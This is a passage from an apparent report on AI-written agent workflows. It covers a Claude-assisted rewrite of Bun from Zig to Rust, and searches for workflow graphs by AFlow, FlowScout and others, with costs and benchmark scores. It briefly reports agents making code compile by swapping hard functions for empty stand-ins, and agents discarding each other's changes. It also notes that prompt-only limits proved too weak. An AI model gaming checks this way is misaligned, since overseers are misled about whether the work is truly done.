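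Sumner's first-hand account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), supports most of this. He gives the same eleven days and a similar amount of code. He reports that every test passed on all six platforms before he merged the rewrite, with none skipped or deleted, which is slightly higher than Anthropic's figure. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the Rust version is running on a very large number of machines.

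Sumner's account also describes a human expert supervising and repeatedly revising the work, rather than leaving a single model-written script to run. Sumner used about 50 workflows, each for a stage such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or repairing failed tests. Before any of them wrote code, he spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should map to Rust. For most of the eleven days, he read the output and had Claude edit the workflows when something went wrong.

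Sumner tried the translation workflow on three files before running it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with each other, because one had set aside everyone's unfinished changes and another had discarded them. The trial had checked translation quality, but this fault appeared only when many agents shared the same files. Sumner had Claude add a rule to the workflow against commands that set aside or discard changes, then resumed it. Later, some agents made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

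Those reviewers show what separate contexts can do. Each change had one author and at least two reviewers, who saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked reasonable but would have freed the same memory twice. A developer could build this arrangement by hand instead of having a model write the graph, but Sumner says he would then have had to write his own harness to keep 64 agents running.

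The work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $114 per original file. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The project shows that dynamic workflows can manage a very large job, but this job was unusually suitable. It had three things that the insect report lacks: a complete list of files from the start, an old program that defined correct behavior, and a test suite with over a million checks that could detect mistakes.

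### Searching for a graph before deployment

If many requests are alike, it can be worth putting more effort into finding one good graph. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early system for this. The system represents a graph as a short program that calls a model several times. Its search keeps the model and its settings fixed, and varies the prompts and the code that connects the calls. It can also insert ready-made steps, such as voting among several answers or reviewing and revising one.

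Each round has four steps. The program picks an earlier graph, a model edits it, the program runs the new version five times on a set of validation problems, and it records whether the edit helped. If graph $i$ has score $s_i$ and there are $n$ candidates, the program picks it with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})}}$$

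With $\lambda = 0.2$, a fifth of the probability is shared equally among the graphs and the rest is weighted toward high scores. Weaker graphs can therefore still be chosen, which is useful because a single edit might turn one of them into a better design. In one search on math word problems, a new reviewing step lowered accuracy because it changed answers without further reasoning. The search recorded the failure and continued from other versions.

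With GPT-4o mini answering the questions, AFlow's graphs averaged 80.3 on six tests, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-designed method and 72.8 for a single call. But the hand-designed methods were general techniques, such as taking a majority vote over five sampled answers, and weren't tailored to each test. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare AFlow with an agent loop. They also found that a good graph for one model may not suit another. On a programming test, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% with a graph found using GPT-4o mini and 90.8% with one found using DeepSeek-V2.5.

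FlowScout, described by Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSCOUT*, adds real tools and a better starting point. It begins with records of past requests, including which tools solved them, and extracts the most common sequence of tool calls. A model then edits this first graph over as many as 30 rounds, by adding or removing nodes, reconnecting edges, inserting branches or retries, and rewriting prompts. A candidate's score is the average of two measures. One is a model's grade for the answer. The other compares the $\hat{K}$ tool calls in the new run with the $K$ calls in the record:

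$$\text{tool score} = \frac{\text{longest series of matching calls in the same order}}{\max(K, \hat{K})}$$

If the record contains calls A, B and C, and the graph makes calls A, X, C and B, the longest matching series has two calls and the score is 2/4. Missing calls and unnecessary calls both lower the score.

Hao and colleagues tested the finished graphs on requests about finance, sports, travel and weather, with GPT-4o mini doing the work.

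| | Tool score | Answer score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 0.390 | 0.627 | 11.4 |
| AFlow | none | 0.617 | 18.4 |
| FlowScout | 0.752 | 0.738 | 22.8 |

FlowScout's results also varied less between repeated runs than the loop's. But the tool score exaggerates FlowScout's lead, since the search had optimized for that measure and the loop may have used other valid tools. On weather questions, the loop had a tool score of only 0.194 but an answer score of 0.638. The answer scores aren't very reliable either. AFlow's graphs called no tools, yet they scored nearly as well as the loop, which suggests that the grading model gave a lot of credit to answers with no real data behind them. The comparison included no hand-built graph with model calls, and the tasks needed at most six tool calls.

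Kumar and colleagues compared graphs found by search with hand-built ones. In one of their methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrote a workflow after seeing its failures. On eight tasks with the same hand-made tools, the resulting workflows averaged 0.69, the hand-built ones 0.55 and a ReAct loop 0.44. Part of the gain came from ordinary code that solved some tasks without calling a model. On three reasoning tasks where the researchers saw no such shortcuts, the workflows found by search averaged 0.73 and the hand-built ones 0.62. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the researchers scored the best of several versions on the same examples they had used to choose it. Another of their methods, which generates a workflow from recorded runs, averaged 0.64 on those three tasks, about the same as the hand-built workflows.

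A search must also be worth the money and time it takes. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search cost about $44, which is trivial for a graph that will handle 10,000 requests but expensive for a single report. FlowScout's search for the finance graph took over 15 hours. Wang and colleagues found that much of AFlow's spending was wasted because its top few graphs performed almost identically. They had the model predict each new graph's score and checked the prediction on only 1% to 3% of the validation problems. This saved up to 83% of the tokens and lowered the average result by 0.61%.

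Searching would be difficult for the insect report whatever the budget, because the search needs a set of similar questions with trustworthy answers. Without one, a model would have to grade the reports, which would cause the same problem as with AlphaEvolve.

### Which benefits of a hand-built graph remain

| Benefit | Graph written for one task | Graph found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before the run | Possible, but someone has to read a new script each time | Possible once, though the code may be long and strange |
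| Separate contexts | Kept | Kept |
| Resuming after a failure | Kept if the runtime saves results | Kept if the runtime saves results |
| Testing before use | Usually a small trial at most | Many examples, if they resemble later requests |
| Domain knowledge | Whatever the model knows and the user explains | Whatever the records and scoring capture |
| Known cost | Weak, since every script differs | Good per request, after an expensive search |

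Inspecting a graph is less useful when the model writes a new one for each task. A developer can study a hand-built graph for a week and then use it for a year, while a user who has just asked for a script will probably glance at its phases and approve it. Automatic checks for missing edges and endless cycles would help because they take no human time. Graphs found by search can also be hard to read. Some of the workflows in Kumar and colleagues' study were Python programs hundreds of steps long that did not use the tools the designers had provided, and the researchers leave the question of how to audit them to future work.

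Limits can also weaken. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes a Claude-written script that copied a hand-built loop in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. The script's limits on tools and commands were only instructions in a prompt. Sumner had the same problem when Bun's tests used up the machine's resources. He decided this needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit memory and processor use, though the machine still crashed several times. A model can write the graph, but important limits should be in code that the graph can't change.

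The cost is also harder to predict. Claude Code warns the user when a workflow schedules more than 25 subagents or seems likely to use over 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't stop the run. It does enforce a hard limit on the number of subagents. Anthropic recommends trying a small part of a large task first, though a small run can miss problems that appear only at full scale, as the Bun trial showed.

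Saving a script for reuse brings back much of what was lost. A team that writes a report like the one on insects every month could keep a script that worked, test it on old questions, learn what it costs to run, and add a step that checks how each study counted. It would then have a static workflow again, with the problem Anthropic describes, because the script would have to suit questions nobody had asked when Claude wrote it.
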